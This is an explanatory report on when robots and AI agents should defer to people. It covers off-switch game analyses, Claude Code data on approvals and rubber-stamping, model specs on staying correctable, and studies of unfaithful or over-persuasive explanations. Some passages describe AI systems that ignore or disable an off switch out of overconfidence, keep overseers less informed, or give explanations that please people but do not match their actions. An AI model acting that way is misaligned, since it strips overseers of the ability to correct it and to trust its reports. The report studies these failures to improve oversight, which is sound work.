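The third option is an approval request. Suppose the person always judges correctly, and so allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting then produces U or 0, whichever is higher. Acting at once always produces U, and switching off always produces 0, so neither can ever do better than waiting. The same must be true on average:

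average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This is the value of information again, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive.

Suppose a robot is about to clear a shelf of old bottles. There is a 70% chance that the owner wants this, in which case clearing the shelf is worth +10, and a 30% chance that the owner is saving some of the bottles, in which case it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot lets the owner decide, the bad case is worth 0 instead of −20, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected harm that the owner prevents.

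The gain from waiting depends on the owner using the switch with good judgment. If a faulty power supply shut the robot down at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to bypass the fault.

### What the argument assumes

The game assumes that consulting the person has no downside. If consulting reduces the value of the outcome by more than 6 in this example, because the owner is asleep or the delay does damage, the robot does better not to wait. The game also gives switching off a value of 0, which assumes that the robot can stop safely, and that assumption is false for a robot tipping a pot of boiling stock.

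People also make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good case then adds 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) and the bad case subtracts 0.3 × 20 × e, so waiting is worth 7 − 13e. This is more than 1, the value of acting without asking, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. An owner who is wrong one time in five is still worth asking if the question itself reduces the value by less than 3.4.

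Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model people as less likely to be wrong when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the owner would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 4.4. It is uncertain whether people are more careful about serious mistakes, and some of the evidence below suggests they are not.

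### A robot that is certain of its goal

The more confident the robot is, the less it expects to gain from waiting. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and changes only the robot's confidence. The last column gives the error rate at which waiting stops being the best option.

| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
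|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

(In the first row, the gain is 5 and not 10 because the robot could switch itself off for a value of 0.)

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, because it would treat any objection as a mistake, and it loses something if there is any chance that the person will wrongly say no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot should wait only if the person is perfectly rational.

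A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would ignore its owner for the same reason.

The danger therefore comes from unjustified confidence. If the robot with the bottles is 99% confident but right only 70% of the time, it calculates that asking is worth 0.2, when asking a perfect judge would actually be worth 6. It skips the question whenever it rates the trouble of asking above 0.2.

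When the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve, the paper gives a formula for the gain:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The number s is how fast the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and c is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the overrides depend on how good the action is, and the second is what it would lose if they were random.

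Designers can make a robot too uncertain about what people want. In calculations with imaginary customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what customers wanted. Too much uncertainty also reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, as a household robot would.

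Another limit of the model, which the paper acknowledges, is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it could find out another way, it might do best to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide by itself. The game also covers only one decision, and a "no" ends it. A real owner can say, "No, only the empty ones," which leaves the robot with something useful to do.

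The game shows when a robot's own calculation favors waiting. Stop commands shouldn't depend on that calculation, because an overconfident robot would ignore them.

### When the robot and the person know different things

The person in the original game knows everything the robot knows. In a kitchen, the robot may have read the date on a bottle, while only the owner knows that they refilled it last week. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when an AI system and a person know different things, the system's best choice can be to act without asking, even if the two have the same goals and the person reasons perfectly.

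In the main example, an assistant has code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
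| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks, "May I run the code?" without saying which kind of code it is. For a person with the old version, running it is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. For a person with the new version, running it is worth +2 on average, so they approve. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

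The assistant does better if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. The person can then work out that any question is about new code, so they refuse if they have the old system and approve if they have the new one. The assistant loses 1 when it runs old code on a new system, but it never crashes the computer, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

But if the assistant can say which code it has, the person can approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. So asking "May I run this code, which is written for the new version?" is better than a bare request or partial independence.

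#### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always wait without lowering the best possible payoff. They also prove that if the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait. Neither result requires the person or the AI to know everything about the situation.

Communication can create both conditions. The AI can always leave the decision to the person if it can report everything it has observed, and it can always decide alone if the person can report everything they have observed. In the file example, the person could instead have told the assistant which version they had, and the payoff would still have been 2.

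Full communication therefore lets a robot defer at no loss, but it doesn't make deferring better than deciding. Which is better depends on things like who is more likely to misjudge the facts and who has to live with the result. The oil belongs to the owner, and the robot may have misread the label, so the owner should usually decide.

#### What a little more communication does

Additional messages never lower the best possible payoff, since the AI and the person can ignore them. But Garber and colleagues argue that additional messages can make the AI wait less often, and they give an example in which the AI can observe three kinds of situation.

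| Messages the AI can choose from | Best average payoff | When the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| One, so it can't tell the person anything | 7.5 | Always |
| Two | 9.75 | In two of the three situations |
| Three, enough to report everything | 10.25 | Always, in at least one of the best policies |

With two messages, the AI can use one for each of two situations, so the person knows which has come up. The AI then handles the third situation alone. In the example, the first two situations can be arbitrarily rare, so one additional message could change an AI that always waits into one that almost never does.

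The example contains a mistake, however. By the paper's figures, the AI would also get 9.75 if it always waited and used one of its two messages for two different situations, so acting alone is only tied for best. The claim that more communication can reduce waiting is still correct, because raising one of the twelve payoffs by half makes acting alone the single best policy.

Giving the person better information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the AI always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the AI does best by running one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, so the person is better off by this measure even though the AI consults them less.

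A more worrying result concerns people who decide from what they can see, without considering why the AI is asking. Garber and colleagues give a case in which telling such a person more lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. An AI that maximized the payoff would then have a reason to keep the person less informed.

A household robot's request should include any relevant information it has that the owner lacks. If the robot says, "This oil is two years past its date. May I pour it out?", an owner who refilled the bottle last week has enough information to decide, which a beep and a flashing light wouldn't provide. A designer also shouldn't judge a robot's messages by how often it waits, because a robot that waits more can serve its owner worse.

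These results assume that asking is free, that there is only one decision, and that the AI and the person coordinate as well as possible. Garber and colleagues don't know how often their more surprising cases arise in reality. They also warn that the payoff may leave out part of what people want. For example, an owner might accept slightly worse results to be asked, but a score based only on clean shelves wouldn't include that preference.

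### How programmers share decisions with an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people share decisions with a machine. It examined when Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands, stopped to ask and when users interrupted it.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. An agent that asks more when it is less certain would produce this pattern. But as Anthropic acknowledges, Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and some questions may be unnecessary. Product features may also affect the figures, such as a mode in which the agent plans before starting work.

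| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
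| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The first and third reasons for stopping, which together account for 48% of stops, are close to what this report calls clarification questions. Approval requests account for only 11%. Users most often interrupted because they knew something the agent didn't, so a good question might have prevented some of those interruptions.

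Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

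Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, interrupting it when it goes wrong. Users who have just approved an action have little reason to interrupt it. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and the product's default settings required new users to approve each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

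The study has other limits. Claude itself classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying records by hand. The data cover one company's product and mostly programming. Programmers can test code before they use it, and in a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A household robot will probably take irreversible steps more often, so monitoring may suit its owner less well.

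### How carefully people check approval requests

The off-switch game depends on the person judging well, but later evidence from Claude Code casts doubt on this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

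In an experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks with an agent, and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

In the bottle example, suppose the owner approves every good action but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 7 − 0.3 × 20 × 0.864, or about 1.8, compared with 1 for acting at once, so the gain from waiting falls from 6 to about 0.8. If the owner catches only 5%, the gain is 0.3, which even a brief interruption could outweigh. If the owner approves everything, asking has no benefit and gives the false impression that somebody checked the action.

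These errors also don't fit the model in the original paper, in which people seldom make serious mistakes. Habit seems to matter more than the stakes here. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful with their own files.

Anthropic has since replaced most approval requests with an automated check, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. In the company's own test, the check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still get through, although he agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that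 people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and they reject single actions much less often. Plans may contain more to object to, so this doesn't prove that people judge them more accurately. But it suggests that a robot clearing 20 bottles should show its owner the whole group once and ask again only before an irreversible step that the owner might not expect. If the robot asked about each bottle separately, the owner would probably get used to saying yes without looking.

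### What developers tell their models about asking

AI companies publish guidance on how their models should behave. This guidance can affect robots, since a language model such as GPT Astra can choose a humanoid's actions. OpenAI calls its guidance the Model Spec. The first version, which *Introducing the Model Spec* presented in 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviors.

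OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the main changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should consider both the wording and the purpose of an instruction. It should check with the user if it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or if a new opportunity has come up that they might want. It should also ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative.

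When a request is ambiguous, a chatbot should cover all the possibilities if it can, for example by writing two versions of an email. A robot can't both pour out oil and keep it, so it has to ask more often or choose the action it can undo.

Under the Spec, a model also shouldn't treat a decision the user might eventually make as one they have already made. If a user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can point this out and help them reflect. In the off-switch game, a confident robot acts on its prediction of what the person would eventually decide. Under the Spec, a robot that expects its owner to eventually agree that the oil should go would still have to let the owner reach that conclusion.

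KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the Model Spec's new section on human oversight, the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. It may disagree with a decision, but Mowshowitz notes that it should then flag the disagreement. This commitment is firmer than the one in the game because it doesn't depend on how uncertain the model is.

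Another change lets users override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz regrets this. For a household robot, it would matter who counts as the user, because a side effect such as a wet floor can hurt someone who never agreed to the risk.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasizing character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask users clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer.

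A company's written guidance describes how it wants its models to behave, but the models may not follow it. OpenAI acknowledges, in a statement that KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". GPT-5.4 failed to ask which object was meant in Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, although the guidance had called for clarifying questions for about two years.

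## Whether explanations help people supervise a robot

In Anthropic's experiment with programming agents, testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. They might have caught more if the agent had explained what it was doing. For an explanation to improve supervision, it has to accurately describe what caused the action, the person has to understand it, and the person then has to intervene better than they would have without it.

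Each claim can hold without the next. Suppose the kitchen robot is taking the olive oil because the date on the label has passed.

- If the robot says, "Item 3 meets disposal condition 2," the explanation is true, but the owner doesn't understand it.
- If the robot says, "It's past its date," the owner understands. But if the robot is already pouring, or the owner has stopped listening after ten bottles, the oil is lost anyway.

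An explanation can also lead to a good intervention without being true. If the robot says, "It's dusty," the owner may object that dust doesn't matter and save the oil. But the owner now believes the robot won't throw out clean bottles, and it will keep throwing out those that are past their dates.

### Answers from a record of the decision

A robot can give a true explanation by looking up what happened. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, built a prototype for robots whose programs keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans. While the program runs, it records each event that affects a decision, such as a new belief, a new goal or the choice of a plan. When the user asks about an action, the system works backward through the record. For the olive oil, it would go like this:

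1. Find the action in the record: "pick up bottle 3".
2. Find the most recent plan that included this action: "discard an old bottle".
3. Find out why the robot chose that plan. It had the goal of clearing old bottles and believed that this one was past its date.
4. Translate the program's terms into ordinary phrases, using a dictionary that someone has written for this robot.
5. Stop there unless the user asks for more. If they do, find out where the belief or the goal came from.

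In one of the prototype's examples, a robot explains why it lifted some rubble, and the user can click on part of the answer to ask why the robot believed it was at that location. Each ongoing task also has its own number in the record, so a robot that is clearing bottles and watching a pan won't explain one task with a reason that belongs to the other.

This answer is true in a strong sense, because the recorded events produced the action. However, the record goes back only to what the robot perceived, so it can show that the robot perceived a date in March, but not why its vision software misread the label. The prototype also can't answer why the robot did *not* do something, although people often ask why a robot chose one option over another. Koeman and colleagues did no formal evaluation, but they showed sample explanations to the developers of a drone program for inspecting oil rigs,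 who thought their users would find them useful.

*Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction robot that records which safety limit made it stop or slow down. If a worker asks, "Why did you stop?", the robot names that limit. If the worker asks why it didn't continue, the robot works out which limit it would have broken by continuing. If the worker asks, "What if I step back?", the robot repeats the safety calculation with the worker in the new position, without relaxing any limit.

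In an example from Xu and colleagues, a robot pauses because a forklift blocks its view. The worker asks why it stopped. After the robot explains, the worker offers to guide it past the forklift, and the robot agrees to continue if the worker stays within one meter on its right. But they demonstrated the design only with a scripted example and simple rules, so nobody yet knows whether it helps real workers.

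### Reasons that a language model composes

A language model can answer almost any why-question fluently, even when it has no record to consult. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt such answers. The model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. Being asked to explain may change the decision. The model may also give a reason because it would please the user.

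*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions every factor that changes the decision and no others. To test the explanation "because it's dusty", someone could wipe the bottle and see whether the robot still takes it. If it does, dust wasn't the cause and the explanation was false. If the robot now leaves the bottle, dust did affect the decision, and an explanation that left it out would be unfaithful.

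Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answer to a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the explanation would have provided 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30% of the possible gain.

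The real explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible gain, depending on the model. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

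These were text questions, and the observers were other language models. An owner who has watched a robot for months may already predict its behavior well, or may find its explanations harder to use than a language model would.

### Robots that write out their reasoning before they move

Some robots write out their reasoning before each movement, so the text could be part of what causes the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea in driving models. The model describes the scene, justifies a maneuver, names it and then produces a path for the car. The researchers checked whether the description matched the image, whether each later step followed from the one before, and whether the path matched the justification.

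| How the model was trained | Passed every check | Path matched the justification | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example drives | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Also rewarded for an accurate path | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
| Also rewarded for an accurate path and consistent reasoning | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Rewarding consistency helped a lot and made the path only slightly less accurate, but the best model still failed at least one check in almost 40% of cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the checking. On a sample of 100 cases, it agreed with the majority of human judges 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check.

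The models did much worse in emergencies. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images of ordinary traffic. The best model produced both appropriate reasoning and an appropriate path in five scenes (7.6%), and the other three models did so in about three each. One model produced an explanation that it should slow down alongside a plan to speed up. A passenger who read that explanation would have had less reason to intervene than one who read nothing. The models' training data contained no computer-generated images, which may have made the test unusually hard.

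Passing every check doesn't prove that an explanation is true. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a model could compute its path in some other way and generate text that happens to match. A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the robot's movement also changes. Two teams did this in simulation with the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA, and got different results.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave a robot a wrong instruction but replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the right one. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), researchers instead changed single claims in the reasoning, for example from "grasp" to "release". The robot's movements didn't shift in the intended direction. Its gripper command differed from the original in 18.8% of the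 edited segments, but also in 19.1% of segments when the researchers inserted correct reasoning, so the changes seem to have had little to do with the content of the reasoning.

The results may be compatible. In the experiment with wrong instructions, the text mattered most in tasks where only language determined the goal. The text may determine which object the robot goes for, while the camera image determines how and when it grips. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) is consistent with this: reversing the conclusion of otherwise plausible reasoning changed a model's navigation decisions, such as whether to turn left or right. If this reading is right, an owner could rely more on "I'm going to get the olive oil" than on "I'm holding it firmly". A designer would need to test each kind of statement separately.

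Even when a robot's reasoning controls its movement, the reasoning can be wrong about the result. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. A robot that says "I'm putting the bottle in the bag" may be describing its plan accurately and still drop the bottle on the floor.

A compromise is to take the facts from a record and use a language model only to word them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) reports that this made a robot's explanations clearer and shorter while preserving their meaning. The method would suit a household robot whose planner records why it chose each bottle. It can't help when a neural network makes a decision without recording a reason, because the language model has nothing to reword.

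### Whether people stop the robot sooner

The robot in *Mirror Eyes* shows its intentions without words. Its screen shows two eyes that turn toward whatever the robot is attending to. In one version, each eye also shows a live mirror image of the object, so a person can see that the robot is about to use the red plate instead of the white one.

The 33 participants told the robot to put a bottle or a can on a plate, and had to say "stop" if it made a mistake. Nobody explained the eyes to them. On average, they stopped the robot after 9.47 seconds with the mirror images and after 10.32 seconds with ordinary eyes. The difference of 0.85 seconds is statistically significant, but small compared with the standard deviation of about 5.6 seconds, which measures how much individual times varied.

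Most of that variation arose because the robot made some mistakes early, by picking up the wrong object, and others about ten seconds later, by choosing the wrong plate.

| Mistake | Ordinary eyes (standard deviation) | Mirror images (standard deviation) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s (2.77) | 4.66 s (1.85) | 0.86 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s (1.31) | 14.58 s (2.90) | 1.18 s |

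The benefit is about 15% of a standard deviation when the two kinds of mistake are combined. Within each kind, it is between a third and a half of a standard deviation, which is still modest. In 0.85 seconds, an arm moving at 25 centimeters per second travels about 21 centimeters. That distance could be enough to keep the oil out of the sink, but it makes no difference if the robot is only putting a can on the wrong plate.

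People's sense of understanding improved far more. Their average rating of how well they could follow the robot's information processing rose from 3.42 to 4.90, more than one standard deviation. The researchers observed that most participants seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate but waited for the arm to move before saying "stop", which may explain why they weren't much faster. Waiting is reasonable, because a robot may look at a plate it isn't going to use. A few people stopped the robot about ten seconds earlier than anyone had with ordinary eyes, so practice might increase the benefit.

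The paper doesn't report how often people stopped the robot when it was doing the right thing. An owner who stops the robot sooner but also interrupts more of its correct actions isn't necessarily supervising it better.

### Whether people give better corrections

A person who stops a robot still has to correct it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns to carry a mug across a table from people who guide it by hand. If the mug's distance from a laptop varies widely between a person's demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on something else. Their system detects this uncertainty, has the robot say, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations.

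Twelve people each taught the robot in three ways. In one, it asked for more demonstrations without saying why. In another, it first performed the movement it had learned so far, to show people what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's behavior, on a scale where the full range from worst to best is 1.

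| Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot | Average change |
|---|---|
| Said nothing more | −0.018 |
| Showed what it had learned | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature led to an improvement, and it differed significantly from the other two conditions. But the learning program also treated those demonstrations differently. When the robot had named the laptop, the program gave more weight to the part of the demonstration involving the laptop, on the assumption that the person had been attending to it. Without this weighting, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, no better than the alternatives. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

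The explanation therefore seems to have helped mainly by making it clearer how the robot should interpret the correction. This is still an advantage, because a robot that hasn't named a feature has no good reason to assume that the person was thinking about it. Naming the feature also changed what people did. They nearly always reported concentrating on it, whereas people who had watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem.

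However, people became less consistent about the features that the robot hadn't named. If the robot named the wrong feature, it might get worse demonstrations than if it had said nothing. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload. Five of the twelve people preferred it, five preferred to see the movement, and two preferred no guidance.

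If the robot is unsure about the date on the olive oil, saying "I'm not sure whether the date matters" should therefore get a more useful correction than asking "Did I do that right?"

Studies of software agents also found that people can feel better informed without supervising better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of agents that operate a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. Earlier in the same research, people could rely too heavily on an agent whose overall process looked reasonable. In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users often failed to notice lapses in their own oversight as they happened. Robot owners' own accounts of how carefully they check their robot's reasons may therefore be unreliable.

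### Explanations that persuade too well

An explanation can make people follow a robot when they shouldn't. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, using an online simulation of an office. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route, so that they would see it make a mistake. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran toward one exit while the robot pointed to another and displayed a message.

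| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| ... because I am a robot? | 25% |
| ... because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| ... because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is phrased as a reason but gives no useful information. The paper's abstract reports that even uninformative explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. The 22% and 25% are higher than the 12% who followed a silent robot, but with about 60 people per message, neither difference is statistically significant, as Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. Only the last two messages made a significant difference.

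The most persuasive message is also the most worrying, because the two exits were equally far away and participants had no way to check whether the robot's was closer. The study is therefore better evidence that people accept a specific reason they can't verify than that they accept an empty one. In a second experiment, a much longer explanation persuaded no more people than the short one and added about seven and a half seconds to the evacuation.

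People have similar trouble with language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations made users rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In another experiment it cites, people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. High trust ratings, like those in many of the robot studies above, therefore don't show that the explanations were true.

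### When an explanation should lower trust

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes how much people trust a robot from how much it deserves to be trusted. A good explanation should bring the two closer, so it should lower trust when the robot has a bad reason. If the robot says it is taking the olive oil because the bottle is dusty, an owner who meant empty bottles learns that it has misunderstood the whole instruction. The owner should then save the oil and check what is already in the bag.

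One way to measure whether explanations help people supervise a robot is to use the off-switch example, which has a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −20. The approval rates below are invented.

| Explanation | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | All actions approved | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 81% | 2.7 |
| Persuasive | 95% | 80% | 90.5% | 1.85 |
| Revealing | 90% | 20% | 69% | 5.1 |

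The persuasive explanation makes the owner approve more actions, both good and bad. A designer who measured trust by the approval rate would choose it, although it leaves the owner worse off than no explanation. The revealing explanation lowers the approval rate from 81% to 69%, entirely because the owner approves fewer bad actions. To find out which kind of explanation a robot gives, researchers have to include mistakes in their experiments and count approvals of good and bad actions separately.

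*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) reports a result that could fit this pattern. The researchers expected people to trust a language model more when its plans came with explanations, but trust didn't change significantly. They suggest that the explanations may have revealed the planner's limitations, but unchanged trust could also mean that people ignored the explanations. People trusted a conventional planner considerably more than the language model, and the researchers conclude that correct plans may matter more for trust than explanations do.

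### What standards and law require

The engineering association IEEE has a voluntary standard for transparency in autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft they helped to write. It sets separate levels for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. These are the draft's levels for users of robots:

| Level | What the robot's user must have |
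|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, such as a simulation |
| 3 | A function that answers "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "What would you do if ...?" |

The draft leaves level 5 undefined for users. It rules out false or deceptive information, so a robot that invents a plausible reason would fall short of level 3, even if its owner was satisfied. The draft also calls for information about the causes of an action in a form the person can understand, so it covers the first two claims about explanations. It includes no test of whether explanations help people intervene better, though Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people overconfident in a system.

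A robot can comply with the draft without explaining itself. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, so a manual may be enough. In one of the paper's examples, a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides that its users don't need level 3 or 4, because the robot has few behaviors and can indicate them with lights and sounds. For accident investigators, level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. A robot with such a log would already have much of what Koeman and colleagues' button needs.

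The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include some AI safety components in products that need an outside safety assessment, so the article may cover only some robots. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar control, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

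Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring would start on August 2, 2026, and those on AI in regulated products on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A robot manufacturer should check the current text of the Act.

Neither the IEEE draft nor Article 14 requires a machine to pause while it answers a question. The draft's level 3 covers actions the robot has already taken, so the robot could meet it by explaining itself after the oil has gone down the sink. Article 14 requires a way for a person to stop the system, but the system doesn't have to stop when the person asks "why." A manufacturer could justify a pause in a fast or dangerous robot by arguing that people can't oversee it effectively unless it waits for them to understand its answer,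 but the article leaves the choice of method to the provider.
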